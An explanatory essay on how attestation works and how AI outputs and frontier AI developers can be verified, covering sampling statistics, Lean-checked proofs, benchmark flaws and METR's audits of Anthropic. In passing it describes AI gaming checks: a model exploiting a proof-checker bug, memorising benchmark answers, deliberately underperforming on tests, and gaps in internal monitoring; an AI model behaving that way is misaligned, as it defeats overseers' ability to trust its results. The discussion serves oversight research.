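IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the reports could face legal liability if the certifications turn out to be flawed. In October the AICPA asked for comments on proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Better criteria would help readers of honest reports, but they wouldn't stop an auditor from signing conclusions that somebody else wrote.

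### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for repeat checks. They were part of the Gujarat package, and studies of PCAOB inspections also support them in a very different industry. Repeat checks work by raising q, the chance of exposure, and rechecking a random fifth of readings was enough in Gujarat. They are easiest when a second person can repeat the measurement, such as by taking another sample from a chimney. They are harder for past conduct, like whether a software company reviewed its passwords last spring, because nobody can go back and watch.

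Assignment by a third party reduces G, the gain from a favourable report, because a client that can't choose its auditor can't reward a lenient one. The evidence from Gujarat is good, but it covers assignment only as part of the whole package of reforms. Assignment also means that auditors have to learn about new clients. This mattered little in Gujarat, where a new auditor could learn to sample a textile plant's waste water in a day. A bank's accounts may take years to understand, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields. Whoever makes the assignments also has to be honest and competent, and an auditor with guaranteed work may become lazy unless somebody checks that work.

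Pooled fees probably do little by themselves. If plants paid into a fund but still picked their auditors, lenient auditors would get the most work and the most money from the fund. Pooling helps mainly by making the assignment of auditors credible, because the client can't withhold payment or haggle over the report.

Rotation, which forces a client to change auditors every few years, has weaker support. It reduces what an auditor can earn from any one client, but the client still chooses the next auditor, and a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win that job. Gujarat's old system limited an auditor to three years at each plant, yet more than a quarter of its readings were false passes. After Enron, three former chairmen of the SEC recommended compulsory rotation for American auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it.

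Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Strausz objects that this could make auditors less honest, because it reduces the future income they would lose if caught. He is right about consulting income from other clients, which belongs in L. But consulting for the company under audit also belongs in G, because that company can take it away as punishment. A ban limited to audit clients removes this threat and still lets the firm consult for everyone else. The American restrictions arrived in the same law as PCAOB inspections, so their separate effect is hard to measure.

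Legal liability makes an attester that is caught pay damages on top of losing income, but too much liability can drive attesters away. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the official documents for new bonds. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, sales of some bonds stalled, and the SEC quickly suspended the rule that required the ratings. In the model in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston), more liability for certifiers can even lower outsiders' trust when organisations have to buy certification at any price. Making the organisation itself liable for false statements works better in that model, but it wouldn't have helped PIP's patients much because the company went bankrupt.

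When the parties who rely on an attester's findings pay for them, the client loses its hold over the attester, and Strobl and Xia's comparison suggests that the findings change as a result. But collecting the money from these parties is difficult. Bond investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' manuals, but from about 1970 the agencies began charging issuers instead. One reason may have been that cheap photocopying let investors share the manuals. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that being paid by buyers can also give the attester a reason to keep them unsure about quality.

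Barnett suggests changing who owns the attester. A non-profit has no shareholders who would profit from careless checking, and in a traditional partnership the partners' own money is at risk if the firm's reputation collapses. Barnett finds that such organisations seem to fail less often than ordinary companies, and that most leading financial certifiers had given up these forms in the years before the 2008 crisis. The timing suggests that ownership may matter, although Andersen was a partnership when it approved Enron's accounts.

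## Trusting AI outputs: checking each one or vouching for the system

An attester needs time to check things, however it is owned or paid, and AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it. Someone who relies on that work can ask for each piece to be checked, or can trust the system because somebody has tested it.

### When producing is cheap and checking isn't

Suppose a law firm has ten lawyers who can each check 16 contract summaries a day. If its AI system writes 200 summaries a day, the lawyers can check 80% of them. If a better system writes 2,000, they can check only 8%, though they work as hard as before. (The numbers are invented.)

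*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. In the model, the cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap between the two costs widens, the share of the AI's work that people can afford to check (the "verifiable share") shrinks.

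The greatest danger in the model comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may gain by automating them anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear some of the harm. Catalini and colleagues think people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they can judge these in seconds.

The number of people able to check AI outputs may also shrink. Junior lawyers learn to judge contracts partly by doing routine work on them, so a firm that automates this work trains fewer people who could check it later. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their argument, but it doesn't show that the number of experts has fallen yet.

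Verification in mathematics no longer has to be human and slow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. An AI model took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. At about the same time, Anthropic put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

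So the cost of checking can fall along with the cost of producing if there is an exact criterion that a machine can apply. A contract summary has no such criterion, because somebody has to decide which clauses matter to the client. The assumption is therefore wrong for formal proofs, partly wrong for software, which computers can test, and still about right for much legal and medical work.

### Four things an attester can vouch for

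The law firm's clients might see a statement about a single summary, the system's error rate, where the summary came from, or the company that runs the system, and each kind of statement leaves something unproved.

| What the attester checks | What a good result shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | This summary fits this contract | Whether the next summary will fit its contract |
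| The error rate on a class of tasks | The system rarely fails on contracts like those in the sample | Whether this summary is one of the failures |
| The origin of an output | A particular system produced the file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the summary is accurate |
| The organisation | The company follows certain procedures | Whether those procedures lead to accurate summaries |

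Clients can easily mistake one of these for another. A company might display its certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems, next to a summary, and a client might think someone had checked the summary. Audits of AI developers also examine the organisation and its systems, and seldom check any particular answer.

Origin is probably the easiest to misread. The best-known system for recording it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera that follows the C2PA standard computes a digital fingerprint of each photograph, adds a record of how and when it took the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Editing software can add its own signed entries. A viewer's software checks the signatures against a list of trusted signers, much as a browser checks a bank's certificate. If someone changes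 the picture without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches.

A valid signature on a photograph of a car crash shows which camera took it. The crash could still have been staged, or the camera could have been pointing at a screen. Similarly, an AI company's signature on a summary would show that its model wrote the summary, but not that the summary is accurate. A missing signature is only weak evidence that a photograph is fake, because a screenshot of a genuine photograph doesn't carry the original signature.

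Catalini and colleagues expect provenance to become more valuable as AI output grows. That seems right where somebody has to take responsibility. If a bad summary costs a client money, a signed record can establish which system wrote it and who was running it, though the client couldn't have used the record beforehand to tell that the summary was bad.

### Proofs that anyone can recheck

An output hardly needs an attester if everyone can check it easily. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that nobody can compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. The determinant,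 a very similar quantity, can be computed that way.

Both proofs come with Lean versions. Every step in a Lean proof must follow explicit rules, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that it does. A sceptical mathematician can download the file and run the check herself, so she doesn't have to trust the company, its AI or a referee.

The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so she still has to make sure that the statement expresses the claim she has in mind. For example, the kernel would also accept a proof that the permanent takes at least n² − 1 steps, which is trivial because the grid has n² entries and each step combines only two numbers. To catch such a mix-up, somebody who knows the field has to read the statement and all the definitions behind it. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so machine checking still reduces the human work.

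The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP also differ in strength. Leaving out constants, Anthropic's shows that the number of steps grows at least as fast as n to the power (log n)^(1/3), while OpenAI's shows the same with the exponent (log n)^(1/4). Both exponents grow without limit, so both proofs settle the conjecture, but Anthropic's result is stronger. "Checked in Lean" is true of both proofs, so a reader can't tell from those words which result is stronger.

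Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. For many of these, nobody had yet run the tests systematically. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none with Lean code.

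Lean's kernel has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. This matters more when an AI writes the proof, because a system that tries millions of ways to pass the checker might find a flaw that no honest mathematician would run into. Running the same proof through a second, independently written checker would reduce this risk.

A dispute from October shows that a formal statement can differ from the announced result. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem in OpenAI's Lean file is weaker than the one it announced. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed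 version. OpenAI has recruited three academics to organise a human review. They have accepted no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement.

### When the evidence is secret

Publishing the evidence would be reckless if it showed criminals how to read other people's bank data. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, but they haven't named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

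Outsiders therefore need an attester. Two days before the joint statement, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that there had been a new, valid discovery relevant to algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. The companies later linked his statement to their findings by explaining that an American government announcement of 2 December, which the NCSC was also discussing, had referred to them.

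The NCSC is a good attester in some ways, because it has expert cryptographers and the AI companies don't pay it to reach a particular conclusion. But it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and in the reported remarks Whitehouse didn't say whether British experts repeated the analysis. If they didn't, the British and American statements may rest on the same check. The NCSC also had some reason to welcome the discovery, though hardly enough to vouch for one it thought was false. It had been urging organisations to switch to newer "post-quantum" cryptography, and Whitehouse used the news to insist that its deadlines weren't optional.

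The companies' conduct is further evidence that the weakness is real. They had planned to move their systems to the newer cryptography over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A company would be unlikely to go to that expense over a weakness it made up.

A bank's security manager can reasonably conclude that she should switch sooner. But she can't learn from "valid" which of her systems is most exposed or what an attack would cost, however carefully she reads. Someone who has found an attack can sometimes demonstrate it without revealing how it works. For instance, an outsider could create a test key and challenge the companies to forge a signature with it, and anyone could then verify the signature. This works only if the attack is practical. A weakness that cut the time needed from a trillion years to a million would be important to mathematicians, but nobody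 could demonstrate it this way.

### What 299 correct answers show

Most AI outputs are neither formal proofs nor state secrets. The law firm can have its lawyers check a random sample of summaries and then vouch for the system, much as a laboratory tests a few coffee machines to judge their design.

By the same formula as for loose wires in coffee machines, a system that got 1% of summaries wrong would have a 4.95% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of getting every summary right in a random sample of 299. So if the lawyers check 299 random summaries and find no errors, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries checked. A sample with one error would need to include 473 summaries to support the same claim as 299 with none. The firm also has to choose the sample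 size in advance, because if it keeps checking until it gets 299 correct summaries in a row, even a poor system will eventually pass.

"95% confidence" means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 1%. That chance also depends, as with the laboratory's certificates, on how many of the systems that take the test are good.

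At half an hour per summary, checking a sample of 299 takes about 150 hours, while checking all 100,000 would take 50,000. However, nearly 1,000 of the 100,000 could still be wrong, and the clients won't know which. The calculation also assumes that the lawyers notice every error. If they overlook three in ten, 299 apparently perfect summaries support an upper limit of about 1.4% on the error rate, rather than 1%.

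A random sample contains mostly ordinary work, so it reveals little about unusual tasks. Suppose that one contract in 1,000 is for hiring a ship, and that the system summarises all of these wrongly. The sample has a 74% chance of containing no ship contracts. The firm's claim of an error rate below 1% would be true, but it wouldn't help a shipowner. The firm could test each type of contract separately, but testing ten types would take 2,990 checks.

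An updated model may behave differently from the one the lawyers tested. If the supplier releases a new version every month, the firm needs 3,588 checks a year to keep its claim current. The firm could save time by giving the old and new versions the same tasks and checking only the answers that changed. That works well for yes-or-no questions, but two summaries of the same contract will nearly always differ.

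Rare, severe errors are even harder to detect by sampling. If one summary in 10,000 contains a mistake that could bankrupt a client, a sample of 299 has a 97% chance of missing the problem. The firm would need 29,956 error-free checks to be 95% confident that such mistakes occur less than once in 10,000 summaries. It would be cheaper to write contracts with deliberate traps and test whether the system misreads them. This can reveal a dangerous weakness quickly, but it doesn't show how often the weakness matters in ordinary use.

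### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual move from checking each output to vouching for the system. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne creams to adults who haven't visited a doctor. The system chooses from treatments approved in advance and doesn't handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

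Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports a weekly sample, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which relies on the company's blog, reports 10% of prescriptions each month. To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written permission from the state.

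If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, we can be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm is below about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is 0.6%. Either rate would be alarming for an acne cream. The true rate is probably much lower, but mainly because acne creams rarely hurt anyone. The choice of a low-risk treatment therefore protects patients more than the review stages do, and the same stages would be inadequate for a dangerous drug.

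The agreement target is also fairly easy to pass. A system whose choices doctors would accept only 90% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, since a doctor who sees the system's choice first may approve a treatment she wouldn't have chosen herself. The test would be more informative if she wrote her own prescription before seeing the system's.

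The monthly sample is likely to catch common errors but miss rare ones. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one prescription is wrong, the chance is 10%. Doctors also review every case in which a patient reports a side effect. This can catch harm that patients notice, but not the case of a patient who uses the wrong cream for months without reporting a problem.

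Other pilots in Utah cover renewals of existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion's system for renewing psychiatric medication needs over 98% agreement on its first 250 cases and over 99% on the next 1,000 before doctors switch to monthly sampling. Legion's larger samples and stricter targets make sense for drugs with more serious side effects.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to an earlier pilot by Doctronic, whose system renews nearly 200 common medicines. The board argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or may have started another drug that interacts with the first. In April, it recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, citing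 the company's monthly reports and the state's power to cancel the pilot, and invited the board to review how often the AI and doctors agreed.

The board wants each output checked, while the state accepts evidence about the system as a whole. The state's position is reasonable for a patient who has taken the same dose for ten years, since a sample will contain many patients like him. The board's position is stronger for a patient whose health has just changed. Legion tries to satisfy both by sending unusual patients, such as those who are pregnant or suicidal, to a human. But the system has to recognise these patients, so its accuracy in sorting them needs a separate test.

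Patients may mistake the state's permission for certification. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health's parent company (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) states that the state does not endorse the technology, and it bars the company from implying otherwise in its advertising. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm, so a patient who relies on a prescription has more protection than TRUSTe gave visitors who relied on its seal.

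### Benchmark scores as certificates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. A score works like an attestation, because people who have never seen the tasks rely on it to choose a model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used programming benchmarks, and advised other developers to do the same.

In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a model has to fix a reported problem in open-source software. A computer then runs hidden tests on the model's changes. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 earlier tasks, with three people checking each, and removed the flawed ones.

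Many flaws got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed to solve. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task hadn't mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

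The models' training data also included some of the answers, because the tasks came from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem. When given only a task's identification number, Google's model produced details of both the problem and the solution. KPMG's staff gained a similar advantage when they obtained the list of audits that inspectors planned to examine.

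The two faults together make a high score hard to interpret. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks. If no model could solve these without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. A higher score would suggest that the model had memorized some answers, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI reports that one of its models solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

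OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, now labels the older benchmark "flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Keeping tasks private would prevent models from memorising them, but then outsiders couldn't discover that a test was rejecting correct answers. Benchmark maintainers could keep current tasks secret and publish them after replacing them, so outsiders could at least audit the old scores.

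### AI systems that check AI systems

If people don't have time to check an AI's work, another AI could do it. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because systems trained in similar ways may share blind spots.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries contain errors. A checker that misses 10% of errors at random leaves 10, and a second one that makes independent mistakes leaves one. But if half of the errors fall in a blind spot that the writer and the checkers share, the first checker leaves 55 (those 50 and 5 others). The second still leaves about 50, and a third or fourth would catch almost none of those.

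Several studies have measured shared errors, and most found many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer. Accurate models and models with similar characteristics did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

When models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

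*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, in which people may have faced more varied questions.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared weaknesses in the models. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and appear to make the same mistake. The audit of SWE-bench Verified makes this a realistic worry, and wrong answer keys might partly explain why accurate models seem to share more errors. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. And these studies tested how models answer questions, not how well they find faults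 in someone else's answer, which can be easier. Still, the results are too consistent across law, forecasting and general knowledge to justify treating two models as independent checkers.

Choosing checkers that differ from the writer should help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that an estimate of how differently two models produce their answers predicts how often they fail together. A buyer could use such a measure to pick a checker, instead of assuming that models from different companies differ. Using copies of the same model to review its work, as Anthropic did with its Lean proof, provides the least variety. The copies can catch a careless slip but probably not a misunderstanding.

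Checks that use tools can add more, because their evidence doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A program can run the code, redo the arithmetic, or confirm that a quoted clause appears in the contract. In the example, a check that caught 80% of errors both inside and outside the blind spot would reduce the 55 left by the first checker to 11. The study of Colombian law similarly recommends better models and answers grounded in sources over voting.

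Software is best at checking what a summary contains. It can find a misquoted clause by searching the contract for the quoted words, but that search can't reveal that the summary left out the clause the client most needed to know about. A lawyer with time to check only a few summaries might therefore let software check the quotations and spend her own time looking for omissions.

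## Auditing AI developers: what an outside auditor can see and conclude

A law firm can test the AI system that summarises its contracts, but the firm can't see which other models the developer is running, how well the developer guards them, or who decided the system was ready to sell. An outside auditor can see some of this if the developer gives her access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how outside auditors should examine frontier AI developers, which it defines as companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. The auditor would check a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards, using information that the public can't get. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and of the product tester UL Solutions. These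 organisations could gain work if the proposal is adopted.

### Why the subject is the company

Suppose an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot and finds that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. Her finding can be true and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditor may have looked at the wrong model. Developers keep many versions at once, including unreleased research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If a company had 20 models and one were dangerous, an auditor who examined three at random would have a 15% chance of including it. Her chance would probably be lower if the company picked the three.

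The company may also leave the model unchanged but loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool, or send some users' questions to a cheaper model. The system may then no longer behave as it did in the audit.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still cause harm inside software that lets it take hundreds of steps and operate other programs.

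Finally, a company that protects its public product well may still protect its own secrets badly. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft.

They therefore want the lead auditor to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so unexplained use in the hardware records could point to a model the auditor hasn't been told about. The auditor also needs to know who wrote the company's safety documents and what pressure they were under to finish, which is why she examines decision-making.

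GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) adds that third parties have mostly tested models from the outside, before release, but some risks depend on how developers use models internally. For example, an AI agent that writes a developer's code and can access the developer's servers could do damage before any customer uses it.

When an auditor examines a whole company, much of the evidence consists of documents and procedures. Michael Power's objection to audits applies most strongly to this kind of evidence, because a company can write an excellent release policy and ignore it. The higher levels of Brundage and colleagues' scheme address this problem by having the auditor rely less on what the company tells her.

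### Four levels of assurance

The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. The last two dates in the table assume that heavy investment starts soon.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Feasible from (as judged in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
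| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. She can send questions to several versions of it, read its reasoning and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous answers. She also sees a few internal documents and talks to key staff, but takes most of what the company tells her on trust. She might report that she found no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She could easily miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, and she would probably miss anything the company hid. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits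 at this level.

An AAL-2 auditor gets partial access to the models' inner workings, along with samples of training logs, records of computing use and unredacted safety documents. She interviews staff in several departments to learn whether they follow the written policies. She also repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that she is testing the model customers use. She can then conclude, for example, that the company's test results were genuine and that it followed its own rules for a particular release. She still assumes that the parts she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

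At AAL-3, the auditor has full access to every model and may examine any system or decision. She stays for years and reviews major decisions as the company makes them, while software monitors for changes. She could conclude that the company has done no secret training above an agreed size. She must trust that the monitoring software works and that at least one of the auditors involved is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues admit that a sceptic who expects the company to exploit every opening still wouldn't rely on this level when the stakes are very high.

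AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings at short notice, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. The auditors could then conclude that the company had kept to agreed limits, even if they suspected it of trying hard to cheat. They would still have to assume that no one had invented a completely new way to evade them. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

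In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable straight away. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because AAL-3 is the first level designed to find lies as well as mistakes. PIP, the breast implant maker, hid its industrial silicone before announced visits and could probably have passed an audit that assumed good faith. Until AAL-3 works, a good audit report depends partly on the developer's honesty.

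The labels could also mislead people, since a customer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement may well read it as a safety grade. A higher number means only that the auditor has stronger evidence, and an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Secrecy and a shortage of qualified auditors are probably bigger obstacles to auditing than cost. A $1 million audit costs one cent per user when divided among 100 million users.

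### From the contract to the published report

The developer and the auditor first sign a contract, which should settle what the auditor will examine, what she must keep secret and what she may publish. They now usually negotiate these terms case by case and keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, partly so that developers can't seek out an auditor who accepts weak terms.

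The developer then gives the auditor access, perhaps in its own offices or on a laptop it monitors. Her tests need protection too, because a developer that saw her questions could train its next model to answer them. A sealed computing environment can in principle let her test a model without copying it or revealing her tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

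Brundage and colleagues report that the institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then dealt with. In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that these companies use themselves, which an outsider with an ordinary account can't examine. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in a later exercise at OpenAI, METR used deep access to find gaps in internal monitoring that public information had not revealed.

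An auditor can learn how a company reached its conclusions by reading internal documents and questioning staff. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR. The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. This finding was about Anthropic's evidence and did not imply that the model was dangerous, since a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is inadequate. METR later issued an updated review.

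Before publication, the developer should have a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues would let it comment only at set points and would record its objections, so that readers can see how the auditor answered them. Developers have sometimes had much more power. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. But if a company does use a veto, the public may never learn that a review existed.

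The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. In the assessment that followed, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information.

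A good report also states what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. If the report discloses the refusal, readers can also treat it as a bad sign, as buyers did with missing appraisals in Autor's market for paintings.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In an assessment published in November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps a company build better AI faster, the company has less time to notice a dangerous new ability and prepare for it.

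METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

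The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Its main evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR acknowledged that this estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the team included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident that growth in computing power didn't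 explain the change, and notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The list shows readers how much they have to take on trust.

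Even so, the public learned something that wasn't in Anthropic's public report. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

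The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also judged that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to reach the second conclusion.

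### Findings that expire and tests that mislead

METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, almost four months later. A developer can release a new model in that time, and can change a model's filters or tools in an afternoon. If a company changes a system every week, and each change has a 10% chance of undermining an audit's main finding, the finding has about a 35% chance of still being true after ten weeks.

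Brundage and colleagues propose checking each thing as often as it tends to change. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine new models when they appear, and use software to monitor the settings continuously. Each finding would name the model and settings it depends on, and would lapse if the company changed them in an important way. UL Solutions' factory visits have a similar purpose, but a factory inspector can compare a wire with an approved list. There is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new audit. The auditor would never finish if every small change counted, but would miss a loosened filter if only new models did.

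A current test can still measure the wrong thing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that fixed benchmarks and short trials reveal little about how AI systems perform in the real world. METR's figure of 1.9 has this limitation, because much AI research isn't a well-defined task with a clear answer. Reports that a model can't do something are also hard to interpret, because the testers may not have tried the right approach or the model may have deliberately done badly.

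Auditors can reduce these problems but not remove them. They can choose their own tests instead of repeating the developer's, and write down in advance what would count as a pass. They can also hide distinctive text in their test questions. If a later model reproduces that text, they know the developer trained it on the test. It also helps to use several methods and publish all the results, as METR did when it reported the 1.4 alongside the 1.9.

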